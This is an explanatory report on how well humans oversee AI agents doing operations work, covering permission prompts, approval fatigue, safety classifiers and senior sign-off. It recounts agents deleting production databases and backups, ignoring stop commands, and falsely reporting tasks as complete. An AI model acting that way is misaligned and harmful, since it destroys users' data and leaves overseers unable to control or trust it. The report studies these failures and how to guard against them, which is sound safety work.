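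A review can take minutes or days, and on a Sunday night the colleague may feel that he is holding up the repair. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 55% of respondents had difficulty reviewing large changes or changes across several files, and 51% had difficulty spotting problems in plausible-looking code. This change is tiny, so the difficulty is that it looks plausible, and a more senior reviewer would be looking at the same two lines. The colleague's review is the last unhurried chance to save the data, because he can reject the change before it reaches production.

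### Watching and interrupting

Once the colleague approves, the engineer can only watch the commands and results as they appear and try to stop a command before it takes effect. At PocketOS, that left about nine seconds. Terraform sends the deletion request early in the run, and once Amazon has accepted it, stopping Terraform does not bring the database back.

The first alert arrives shortly afterwards:

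```
22:47 CRITICAL order-service: cannot connect to orders-prod
```

The data is already gone. The alert may not even worry her, because the plan told her to expect 25 minutes of downtime.

Watching works better for mistakes that develop slowly. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. The most common reasons for intervening were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), taken a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they asked (51%). Only 34% named a risky or destructive command. Such commands may simply be rarer, but an engineer also has to catch them almost at once, whereas a misunderstanding can be corrected over several minutes.

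How an operator stops an agent also matters. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) describes a Meta researcher who let an agent called OpenClaw sort her email. The agent began deleting messages in bulk and continued despite repeated stop commands from her phone, until she ended the process by hand. A stop command is another instruction for the model to interpret, but ending the process or revoking the agent's credentials works regardless of how the model responds.

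Interrupting an agent is also risky because it can leave a change half finished. At DataTalks.Club, Grigorev rightly stopped a run, and the agent then destroyed the course platform while cleaning up after it.

### Inspecting the result

Terraform finishes building the new database. The database is empty, but it accepts connections, so the alert clears. The agent looks for the backup and cannot find it. A careful agent would report this, but another might create empty tables so that the order service starts, then announce that the upgrade is complete. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 41% of respondents said they often encountered agents that claimed to have finished while parts were missing or broken.

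The engineer can now inspect the agent's report, the monitoring dashboards and the system itself. She has time to be thorough, but new orders are going into an empty database, which will make the repair harder. Counting the orders will reveal the problem, which a connection test would miss. Zhu and Cai argue that a persuasive transcript is generally weaker evidence than a verified final state. Here, checking that state shows her what the shop has lost. She can stop further damage, but she can recover the orders only from a copy that the deletion did not reach.

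Inspection could have prevented the loss if the shop had first run the whole procedure in staging, on a realistic copy with the same backup settings. The staging database would also have come back empty, and the engineer would have learned about the backups without losing real data. Inspecting afterwards is a reasonable safeguard for actions she can undo, but she needs to rehearse irreversible ones and inspect the results before running them in production.

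### Huang's three levels

In this example, two people approved the work and the shop still lost its orders. Huang's explanation for failures like this is that users authorise tasks, such as "repair the upgrade", and systems set permissions for operations, such as which commands an agent may run and which need confirmation, but harm appears in outcomes. In Huang's example, a user can approve 47 operations in a row, and the record of those approvals will not show what outcome they lead to.

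*Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) defines the same idea formally. Each action in an agent's sequence has a condition that must hold when the agent takes it. If every condition holds, the sequence is locally authorised. The organisation also has a global policy that covers the actions taken together. A compositional failure occurs when a sequence, or a set of sequences, is locally authorised but still violates the global policy.

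The shop's repair fits this definition. Suppose one rule allows the agent to delete a database that has a backup less than a day old, and another allows it to create an empty database to receive a backup. Both conditions hold when the agent acts, but the deletion destroys what the repair needs later. Neither rule includes the global policy that every order in the database before the repair must still be there afterwards.

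But the example also counts against part of Huang's argument. One operation caused the loss, not a build-up of 47 harmless steps, and Terraform's output showed that operation in advance. A single request also deleted the data at PocketOS. Huang is right that no single action triggered a hard stop at Replit, but the agent there deleted the records with a database command that a rule against destructive commands could have stopped. Checks on single operations failed in these cases because they were missing or because the reviewer didn't see what the operation would do, which is a reason to improve the checks rather than give up on them.

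Huang's argument is stronger when damage actually accumulates. An agent told to cut costs might shorten the shop's backup retention period on Monday, remove an idle second copy of the database on Tuesday, and delete old exports on Wednesday. A sensible engineer could approve each step. By Thursday, a single disk failure would be enough to lose the shop's orders, and no engineer will have seen a prompt about that risk.

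As a remedy, Huang favours tools that have the user approve a desired end state before the work begins. Huang argues that if nobody can formally specify the expected outcome, the user has granted a licence rather than delegated a task. The shop's engineer could specify version 16, encrypted storage, and the same orders as before. This would help only if something compares the orders before the old database is deleted, because a later check could only confirm the loss. Much operations work also starts with a fault that nobody understands yet, so the engineer can't describe the solution, though she can usually still say what must not change.

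### Deciding which actions need a person

Huang criticises existing rules for leaving this problem open. The European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems but doesn't specify at what level, and Singapore's governance framework for agents relies largely on identifying risky actions beforehand. The criticism is fair, but a team still has to identify risky actions because nobody can approve every step of a long task.

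Researchers, companies and government institutes that met in Singapore in May 2026 concluded that people should make structured decisions at defined points, and that how closely they intervene should depend on an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. The options include approving actions beforehand, monitoring them live, reviewing them in batches and using AI to help with oversight. Teams can relax the requirements as an agent proves reliable.

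A team can turn this into a rule by asking whether it can undo the action and from which copy, how much a mistake could affect, and whether the action touches secrets, personal data, access rights or the safeguards themselves. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a way to apply the answers, which is to block some actions outright, allow low-risk ones automatically and send everything else to a person. An operations team's rules might look like this.

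| Action | Can the team undo it? | Blast radius | Sensitive? | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a server's status | Nothing to undo | None | No | None, but keep a log |
| Restart a staging server | Yes | Small | No | Inspect the result |
| Roll back a production release | Usually | Large | No | The delegating engineer approves |
| Read customer records or stored credentials | No, if they leak | Varies | Yes | The delegating engineer approves |
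| Change access rights or backup settings | Usually | Large | Yes | The engineer approves and a colleague reviews |
| Replace a production database | Only from a separate copy | Large | Yes | Both approve, after a test restore |
| Delete a production database and all its backups | No | Large | Yes | Block |

Teams have to sort actions by their effect, because the text of a command can be misleading. For example, `terraform apply` could belong in almost any row. The shop's repair seems to belong in the second-to-last row but actually belongs in the last one, and only someone who knows where the backups are can tell.

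The target of an action can also be larger than it appears. Ji and colleagues found that agents exceeded the necessary scope in 59.8% of runs on deployment and traffic control and in 77.2% on infrastructure and monitoring, compared with at most 37.6% in any other area. In those two areas, an agent often has to edit a mechanism that many services share, even when the instruction names one small object. Ji and colleagues recommend keeping a human in the loop there. When sorting, a team that uses coarse categories blocks safe work, while one that uses very fine categories has to maintain a long list of rules.

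### When the agent decides to ask

An agent can also create a checkpoint by stopping to ask. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule for when it should:

escalate ⇔ *p*(success) < τ, or the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds the agent's budget

Here *p*(success) is the estimated probability that the action will succeed, and τ is a threshold the team chooses. Suppose τ is 0.8. The shop's agent has confirmed that a recent backup exists, so it estimates its chance of success at 0.95 and does not stop. It based this estimate on the same incomplete information as its plan. If it had known what would happen to the backup, it would have been less confident, but it would also have proposed a different action. The first condition therefore works when the agent knows it is missing information, but fails when it is confidently wrong. The second condition doesn't depend on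 confidence, but it works only if someone has classified replacement as irreversible.

Agents notice some gaps. Ji and colleagues found that agents asked more often as the description of the target became vaguer, though the rate ranged from 1.7% of runs in one combination of agent and model to 44.5% in another. A larger blast radius had little effect on how often they asked. Ji and colleagues suggest that a missing target gives the agent a question someone can answer, such as which of two servers the user means, whereas danger alone does not. The shop's engineer named her database precisely, so the agent had no such question to ask.

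Pochampally found another weakness by giving ten models the same situations in two forms, one where the model judged a proposed action and one where it had to carry out the task with tools. Every model asked the user less often when it was acting. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, for example, went from asking 47.5% of the time to 4.2%. The two forms differed in several ways, so the experiment does not explain the drop, but it shows that a model's cautious answers about hypothetical actions are a poor guide to how often it will stop to ask the user.

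Since models follow explicit rules well, "ask before you delete anything in production" should work better than "ask if you are unsure". But the agent still has to recognise that the rule applies. If the PocketOS agent believed, as it later claimed, that its deletion would affect only staging, a rule about production would not have stopped it.

*Designing for Doubt* (2026) uses checks outside the agent to decide whether an action can proceed, so they work even when the agent has no doubts. In its example, a user asks for a $500 bonus for Sarah, and the company has two employees who fit. One check blocks the payment because the employee number and the reason are missing. A second blocks it until the conversation contains an explicit approval. Neither check would stop the agent in the shop, because no information was missing and the engineer had approved a plan to recreate the database.

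## How often do people catch a dangerous action, and why do they miss it?

How well a human checkpoint works depends on how likely the person is to notice a mistake. The most direct measurement of this for permission prompts comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a product announcement of 7 August 2026.

### Anthropic's test of permission prompts

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

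Testers caught the dangerous command if they refused that one prompt, and 143 of them (13.6%) did. Anthropic also tested the same commands in auto mode, where a second model, the classifier, checks the agent's actions so that the user doesn't have to. The classifier blocked 937 of the commands (89%). Anthropic reports that it blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that it allowed. The other figures in the table were calculated from these by subtraction.

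| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers did little to cover the classifier's gaps. Together, they would have stopped 943 commands, barely more than the classifier alone. Testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands the classifier let through, or about 5%, so they did even worse than usual where a second check would have helped most. Perhaps the danger in those commands was harder for both to detect.

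Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The testers' drop is consistent with approval fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity both identify such fatigue as a core vulnerability of approving actions one by one. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people rather than tracking the same people as they tire. If the testers who reached 50 prompts also clicked fastest, that would explain part of the drop. Anthropic does not report how the vendor chose when to make the swap.

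### How far the result applies to production work

The testers had nothing to lose, which matters more than the margin of error of about two percentage points either way for 1,053 testers. Someone who assumes that a test environment is disposable can reasonably approve a deletion there. An engineer whose customers' orders are at stake has more reason to read the prompt, which suggests that the catch rate in production is higher than 13.6%.

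But other features of the test suggest that people would catch fewer dangerous actions in real work. The testers knew they were being evaluated, which probably made them more careful, and the command was clearly dangerous. Real mistakes are often harder to spot. In the online shop example, the agent asked to run `terraform apply upgrade.tfplan`, which looked like part of the job.

Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, which supported its decision to make auto mode the default for most subscribers a week later. The announcement doesn't state how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in the same sessions, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic's earlier tests make excessive blocking an unlikely explanation for the result. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic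 employees' agents. It also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped, somewhat worse than in the August test.

Anthropic also examined real sessions, where users had more at stake. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained an action that the user had not explicitly requested and that did production-level harm, such as deleting rows from a live database. In auto mode, 2.4% did. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The comparison also leaves out sessions that the safety systems did not flag.

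Even so, Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. In the earlier post, it said auto mode is not a "drop-in replacement for careful human review" on such systems. This advice is consistent with the August result if careful reviewers catch many more dangerous actions than the testers did. They may well do so, but the test did not measure careful review, so an operations team cannot use it to estimate its own catch rate. The safest conclusion is that a permission prompt alone does not make people careful.

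### What a low catch rate means when danger is rare

If 5 of every 1,000 prompts are dangerous and a reviewer catches 13.6% of those, the reviewer stops 0.7 on average and approves 4.3. Late in a session, when the reviewer catches only 5%, about 4.8 get through. An engineer who answers 100 prompts a day would reach 1,000 in two working weeks.

The figure of 5 in 1,000 is an assumption, since nobody has published the true rate for operations work. For comparison, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) classified 0.8% of agents' tool calls on Anthropic's public interface as irreversible, though users presumably wanted most of those calls.

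Even a reviewer who has a 90% chance of catching each dangerous command, independently of the others, has a 41% chance of missing at least one of the five (1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41). A single missed command could delete a production database along with its backups.

### What approval rates can show

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and thinks a rate this high suggests that many of them click by reflex. But the rate alone isn't enough to establish that. In the example above, a perfect reviewer who refused only the dangerous commands would approve 99.5% of prompts, and a reviewer who never read anything would approve 100%. Real users refuse about 3%, more than the perfect reviewer would, presumably because they also refuse commands that are merely unhelpful. We can't tell whether people are careful without knowing which prompts they refused, and the August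 test provides that information for one prompt per tester.

In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of all respondents said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Wu and colleagues similarly treat this as a habit rather than a mistake, because a quick approval can be reasonable for a familiar, low-risk action.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, so the 97% approval rate evidently does not reflect a general habit of saying yes. Users may read plans more carefully, because plans arrive less often and describe the work in terms they can judge. But a plan also contains more to object to. If a plan had 16 steps and users objected to each step independently 3% of the time, they would reject 39% of plans without being any more attentive (1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.39). Rejecting a plan is also a normal way to ask for a better one. The 39% does not measure how often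 people notice that a plan would destroy something.

The 97% also excludes prompts that users have switched off. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have run Claude Code with permission checks bypassed or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collects 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had approved actions automatically. In 31, the prompt was uninformative because it showed the command but not its effect on the files. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains. Reading the prompt more carefully would not have helped much in such cases unless the user had also opened the script. The August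 testers' command, by contrast, was clearly dangerous as written.

### Do people supervise better with experience?

In February, Anthropic published data on how Claude Code users' habits change with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share had risen to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping.

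Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each action in advance and rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work, watch it, and step in when something goes wrong. On this reading, experienced users supervise at least as well as before with less wasted effort, and requiring them to approve every action would add friction without necessarily improving safety.

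Experienced users may also be supervising less. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even they leave the agent alone in more than 90% of turns. The rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% of turns may not mean closer supervision either. If experienced users give the agent bigger tasks, each turn contains more actions, and with twice as many actions per turn, 9% would amount to fewer interruptions per action than before. Anthropic acknowledges that harder tasks could account for the rise, and that its own default settings push new users towards approvals. People who disliked the agent's mistakes may also have stopped using it before their 750th session.

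Users' reasons for interrupting slightly favour the sceptical reading. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Anthropic does not list preventing a harmful action among the common reasons, though a correction can prevent harm.

The data therefore show that people are moving from approving actions to watching them, but do not measure how well they watch. This is sensible for writing code because a developer can test the result before releasing it, which Anthropic notes makes software unusually easy to supervise. A command run against production takes effect before anyone can test the result, as the deletion at PocketOS showed.

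### Why people miss mistakes when they are looking

The August testers may not have been trying very hard, but most participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) were. The 36 participants completed short Python tasks with a coding agent, and the researchers recorded what each one checked. Some of the agent's solutions had a silent defect, meaning they violated a requirement but passed the task's automatic checks. The instructions warned that those checks covered only basic functionality.

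Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Participants did some checking beyond what the task required in 65 of the 71 cases, so a lack of activity does not explain their failures. In 23 of these, the checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 40 cases they tested something related to the requirements, and in 35 they produced evidence that exposed the defect. In five of those 35 cases, they looked at the evidence but did not see what it meant.

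For example, one agent had to reconcile a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds. A test with a cancelled charge would look thorough but miss the bug, while a test with a charge and an equal refund would expose it immediately by giving the wrong balance. A connection test on the online shop's new database has the same weakness as the cancelled-charge test.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. An engineer with dozens of prompts a day cannot spend ten minutes on each. Participants with greater Python skill were better at detecting defects, but those with more experience of agentic tools were not, which is evidence against the idea that people learn to supervise agents simply by using them.

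Participants also seemed more vigilant just after seeing the agent fail. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. This is only a hint that a single success may be enough to restore trust, because just six people contributed to the second figure. The study also concerned finished code rather than permission prompts. It is still useful as independent evidence, because the researchers, at the National University of Singapore and the MIT Media Lab, had no approval product to defend.

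### Four explanations from research on automation

Psychologists and engineers studied this problem long before language models existed. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". As Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) summarise it in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, the more an automated system can do, the more its operator's skills and awareness fade, so the operator is least prepared when intervention matters most. An engineer who has left database upgrades to an agent for a year must judge the agent's next upgrade without having done one recently. A better agent makes this worse in one respect, because it fails less often and so gives the engineer less practice at spotting failures.

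A related problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when it is wrong. People are also more likely to agree with a recommendation if they see it before forming their own view, an effect psychologists call anchoring. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a 2019 experiment in which Green and Chen asked participants to decide pretrial cases with or without an algorithmic risk score. The score did not make the decisions more accurate, because participants anchored on it. An engineer is in the same position when an agent gives a diagnosis along with its proposed fix, and the agent's explanation is usually fluent and confident.

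An engineer can also lose situation awareness, the perception and understanding of the system's state. Engineers who watch an agent carry out a migration have to work out from scrolling output which files are where, which they would know if they had done each step themselves. Grigorev at DataTalks.Club lost situation awareness in this way when the agent replaced the state file. He needed to know that the file had changed, so reading the `terraform destroy` command more carefully would not have helped.

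Eric Brandwine, a vice-president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, adds a social explanation, the normalisation of deviance. People take a shortcut, nothing bad happens, and the shortcut becomes the normal way to work. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* reports his example of an emergency-room nurse who responds to every alarm on the first day, becomes less disciplined after weeks of false alarms, and eventually misses a real emergency. Brandwine expects people who approve agents' actions to decline in the same way, from doing a good job to an okay job to a poor one. He would still hold whoever deployed the agent responsible for an outage.

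This is his professional judgement, without measurements, but the rarity of dangerous prompts supports it. If 5 prompts in 1,000 are dangerous, an engineer who approves every prompt without reading it will be right 199 times for every time she is wrong. Almost every quick approval saves time and does no harm, so she comes to believe that reading is unnecessary.

Knowing about the danger does not seem to stop people from approving actions without close review. In Wu and colleagues' survey of developers, 70% of those aware of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more casually.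 Developers who worked on safety-critical systems also reported more approval without close review than others did. A survey at one point in time cannot establish causes, but this one suggests that warning engineers about incidents like the one at PocketOS will not be enough.

### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues combine these findings into a stronger claim, that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their August 2026 position paper reports no new experiment.

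The argument is that the person overseeing an agent has too much to do. She is trying to get her own work done, and is also supposed to judge each action as an expert would, keep track of the plan, and foresee the consequences. The agent produces plans, commands and results faster than she can read them. She copes by taking shortcuts, such as trusting a fluent summary, and her attention fades as she approves more actions. Meanwhile she gets less practice at the underlying work, and new staff may never learn it. After some months she is worse at overseeing the agent than when she started, and the agent may be doing more.

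Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers train and evaluate models partly on users' reactions. If they count a tired engineer's approval as a sign of good work, training can favour whatever tired engineers approve, such as confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. Those would weaken later oversight further. This can happen without any developer intending it, as long as people approve incorrect work, as 910 of the August testers did. Mitchell and colleagues present the loop as a risk and do not show that it has happened.

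The claim covers both attention, which can fade within an afternoon, and skill, which fades over months or years. The fall from 17% to 5% is fair evidence that attention can fade that quickly. No study described here has followed engineers who supervise agents for long enough to show whether they lose skill. Support for the claim about skill comes from other research, including work on medicine and essay writing, and from developers' reports of feeling distant from their code. That claim is plausible and has a long history in other automated fields, but it is unproven for operations engineers.

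Mitchell and colleagues consider three objections. One is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a result for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise, and that agents are improving too fast for people to adjust. The distinction between results and actions is convincing, but the claim about speed is harder to assess. Anthropic's February data could be a sign that users are adapting, if the extra interruptions reflect better judgement.

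Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with another objection, that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. But they warn that an explanation can be wrong or anchor the reviewer's judgment, and that no interface relieves a reviewer's fatigue. Grigorev's case supports their warning about explanations, since the agent's explanation helped persuade him.

The last objection is that well-aligned models, which reliably do what people intend, will make oversight unnecessary. The paper replies that nobody has demonstrated such models, that regulations require oversight now, and that training on the preferences of inattentive users may reward the wrong behaviour. Operations teams have a simpler reason to keep oversight, since even a well-intentioned agent can mistake a production volume for a staging one.

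### Which remedies have been tested?

Mitchell and colleagues list six kinds of remedy. Most of the research behind them comes from other settings, such as medical alerts or AI advice on a single decision. The table pairs each kind with the closest evidence from people who supervise agents.

| Kind of remedy | Example for an operations team | Closest evidence from agent supervision |
|---|---|---|
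| Strategic friction | The engineer writes down her own diagnosis before seeing the agent's | Dissanayake and colleagues: people who caught defects had spent longer on the task |
| Decision design | The agent asks only about consequential actions and presents related ones as a single diff | Wu and colleagues: developers who inspect diffs report fewer careless approvals |
| Behavioural monitoring | The team plants known errors, called canaries, and watches whether review times shrink | Anthropic: a planted command revealed how few testers were reading |
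| Training and exercises | Engineers regularly do an upgrade without the agent | Dissanayake and colleagues: detection improved after participants saw their first results |
| Workload and scheduling | Reviewers take breaks and rotate | Anthropic: catches were rarer after 50 prompts |
| Role design | The reviewer has no output target to meet | Wu and colleagues: developers under more pressure to keep up approved more code they did not fully understand |

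None of these studies tested a remedy. People who spent longer on a task may have caught more defects because careful people work slowly, in which case forcing a careless person to wait would achieve little. The closest evidence comes from Dissanayake and colleagues, who found that the share of silent defects fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Between rounds, participants learned how their first solutions had done, but they had also had more practice and may have begun to suspect a trap, as one of them said in an interview. Dissanayake and colleagues state that they did not evaluate any intervention, and Wu and colleagues leave it to future studies to test whether previewing an action's effects improves decisions.

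Anthropic's classifier is the only alternative that has been compared directly with ordinary approval. It replaces the reviewer for most actions and does not make her more alert, though it might help her indirectly by leaving fewer prompts to answer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues for this using a model of a reviewer who tires. A guard that escalates five hundred of a coding agent's actions to her each day can be less safe than one that escalates five, because the routine requests use up the attention she needs for the dangerous one. This result comes from modelling, not from observing people, and it depends on the guard picking the right five.

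Several of the remedies also have drawbacks. Mitchell and colleagues note that users may dislike systems that make them think harder. They also warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, which an employer could use to judge performance, and that reviewers may learn to satisfy whatever the employer measures. For example, an engineer who knows that her team times her reviews can leave the prompt open while she does something else.

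Canaries, or planted test prompts, are harder to pass without reading. The August study shows how to plant one safely by changing the text of a prompt while the command behind it stays harmless. An operations team could do the same a few times a month, using commands that resemble its own real mistakes, to measure its own catch rate instead of relying on one from 1,053 people outside the team.

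## Does sign-off by a senior engineer make changes safer?

Most of the people in those studies were checking work they had delegated to an agent themselves. A company can also require approval from someone who did not delegate the task, often a senior engineer. Amazon reportedly planned such a rule for AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level staff, though it denies introducing one. Companies have long had similar rules for changes made by people, so there is older evidence about them.

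### What a second person can add

A senior engineer may know things about a system that nobody wrote down. In the online shop example, the engineer who set up the database years ago might remember that deleting it also deletes its backups. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reports a similar hidden dependency at CodeRabbit, a code review firm, where an AI assistant wrote code that looked valid but relied on false assumptions about the underlying system. David Loker, a vice-president there, said the code might have passed a quick review and would have taken down the production database.

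A second reviewer is also more independent than the engineer who delegated the task. That engineer wants the task finished, has read the agent's explanations and may have approved several earlier steps. Mitchell and colleagues point out that an agent's user is now usually its overseer as well, and a second reviewer separates those roles. Second reviewers lose some of that independence if they read the agent's explanation before they look at the change, because it can anchor their judgment too.

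Finally, sign-off makes the change wait while a senior engineer looks at it. At DataTalks.Club, only Grigorev had to approve `terraform destroy` before it ran. If a colleague had even just asked why the command was necessary, he might have checked the state file.

### Evidence on formal approval

Many large companies send significant changes to a change advisory board, which approves or rejects them. The best-known evidence against these boards comes from DORA's *State of DevOps 2019*. DORA, Google's DevOps research programme, surveys people who build and run software.

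DORA measured heavyweight approval processes, in which an outside body (such as a board) or a senior manager had to approve significant changes, and lightweight, clearly understood ones. Respondents whose organisation had a heavyweight process were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers at delivering software. According to *State Of DevOps Report*, a summary on Martin Fowler's website, low performers took months to put a finished change into production, and 46–60% of their changes failed. Elite performers took under an hour, and fewer than 15% of their changes failed.

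Companies adopt heavyweight approval mainly to prevent failed changes, but DORA found no evidence that it was associated with fewer of them. The data supported the hypothesis that extra approvals slow delivery, so companies release larger batches less often and more changes fail.

In their 2018 book *Accelerate*, Forsgren, Humble and Kim found no correlation between outside approval and failure rates in the surveys from 2014 to 2017 (quoted in Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*). One sentence in the 2019 report, read literally, links heavyweight approval to fewer failures in an earlier survey, but this is probably loose wording.

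These are correlations in survey answers, so they cannot show what approval causes. DORA notes that companies often add approvals after releases go wrong. If the companies with the most failures also set up the most approval boards, the boards could prevent some failures and the survey might still find no link between boards and fewer failures. DORA's warning that more approvals will make things worse is therefore stronger than its evidence. The survey also predates AI agents, so a person had usually written each change and could explain it.

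DORA's finding concerns approval by people outside the team, so it applies more to a senior engineer from another department than to one on the same team. DORA recommends review by a teammate, which also satisfies regulations that require someone other than the author to approve a change.

For *Implementing technology change*, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) analysed financial firms' own records of over a million production changes made in 2019. Review boards approved more than 90% of the major changes the FCA examined, and some firms' boards had not rejected any, according to HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021). Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* reports that the FCA suggested boards may be doing "flight control" more than assurance. As with permission prompts, a high approval rate does not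 prove carelessness, since engineers may withdraw or repair bad proposals before the board sees them.

### What reviewers find when they read code

Code review offers closer evidence, because the reviewer reads the change itself. *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015) reports that at Microsoft only about 15% of reviewers' comments indicated a possible defect, while at least half concerned how easy the code would be to maintain. *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) found that developers at Microsoft mainly wanted reviews to catch defects, but that reviews dealt with defects less than the developers expected.

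*Code Reviews Do Find Bugs*, a post on the blog Entropic Thoughts, correctly objects that the share of review comments that concern defects is not a detection rate. If each review had four comments, and each comment independently had a 15% chance of concerning a defect, nearly half of the reviews would raise at least one defect (1 − 0.85⁴ ≈ 0.48). To know how well reviewers detect defects, we would also have to count the defects they missed.

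Czerwonka and colleagues report that developers considered 33% of review comments on their code useful when the reviewer had never seen that part of the code, and about 67% by the reviewer's third review of the same part. When choosing a reviewer, knowledge of the particular system may therefore matter more than seniority, and a very senior engineer from another team might start near 33%.

### When agents double the number of changes

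In the older studies, reviewers could more or less keep up. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened at a mid-sized software company after its chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double, within a year, the number of pull requests they merged. A pull request is a proposed change that colleagues can review before it is merged, or accepted, into the main code.

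The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. By the end, active developers averaged 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the figure for early 2025. The company's total volume grew 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle on average.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
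|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month but approved roughly twice as many changes without comment. Reviewers probably read changes less carefully, because reading so many more with the same care would have led to more comments, although a reviewer can also read a change carefully and have nothing to say.

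Careful review also became slower. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests with a written human comment took about 63 hours or more from first edit to merge. This threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. The company's overall times recovered because more changes were merged without this kind of review.

This evidence comes from one company with a generous AI budget, and other evidence is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations. Throughout the study period, people reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without traces of AI, and the rate for those with traces was typically about 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappears when the study weights the data by contributor, which suggests a few prolific contributors account for it.

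*On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that most pull requests made by a person with AI in open-source projects closed without explicit review. Contributors who owned none of the code got theirs approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. A senior sign-off rule is meant to give changes from such contributors more scrutiny.

Some projects seem to skip review selectively. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) looks at projects that merge some changes without review. In these projects, 69% of agents' pull requests for tests went unreviewed, compared with only 25% of those for bug fixes. For people's pull requests, the rate hardly varied with the type of change. This pattern is consistent with reviewers saving their time for riskier work.

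### What flat revert rates can show

Less human review did not visibly harm quality at He and colleagues' company. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which they describe as essentially flat, and the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly. Reverts should have risen if human reviewers had been stopping many obvious defects and nothing had replaced them. This is reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it does not show that human review was useless, because automated review expanded at the same time.

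The number of reverts can also grow while their share of pull requests stays flat. If 2 of every 100 pull requests are reverts and a company goes from 100 pull requests a day to 310, its reverts rise from 2 a day to about 6. He and colleagues estimate that with AI use, each developer's reverts grew 1.4-fold while their total pull requests grew 1.8-fold. The share of reverts fell, but there were more failures to deal with, and customers notice the number of outages.

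A revert also requires someone to notice a problem, trace it to a change and decide to undo that change. Engineers often write a further fix instead. He and colleagues looked for such fixes and found that authors were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. They call this check suggestive because they could not link a fix to the lines it repaired, and they acknowledge that their measures miss incidents.

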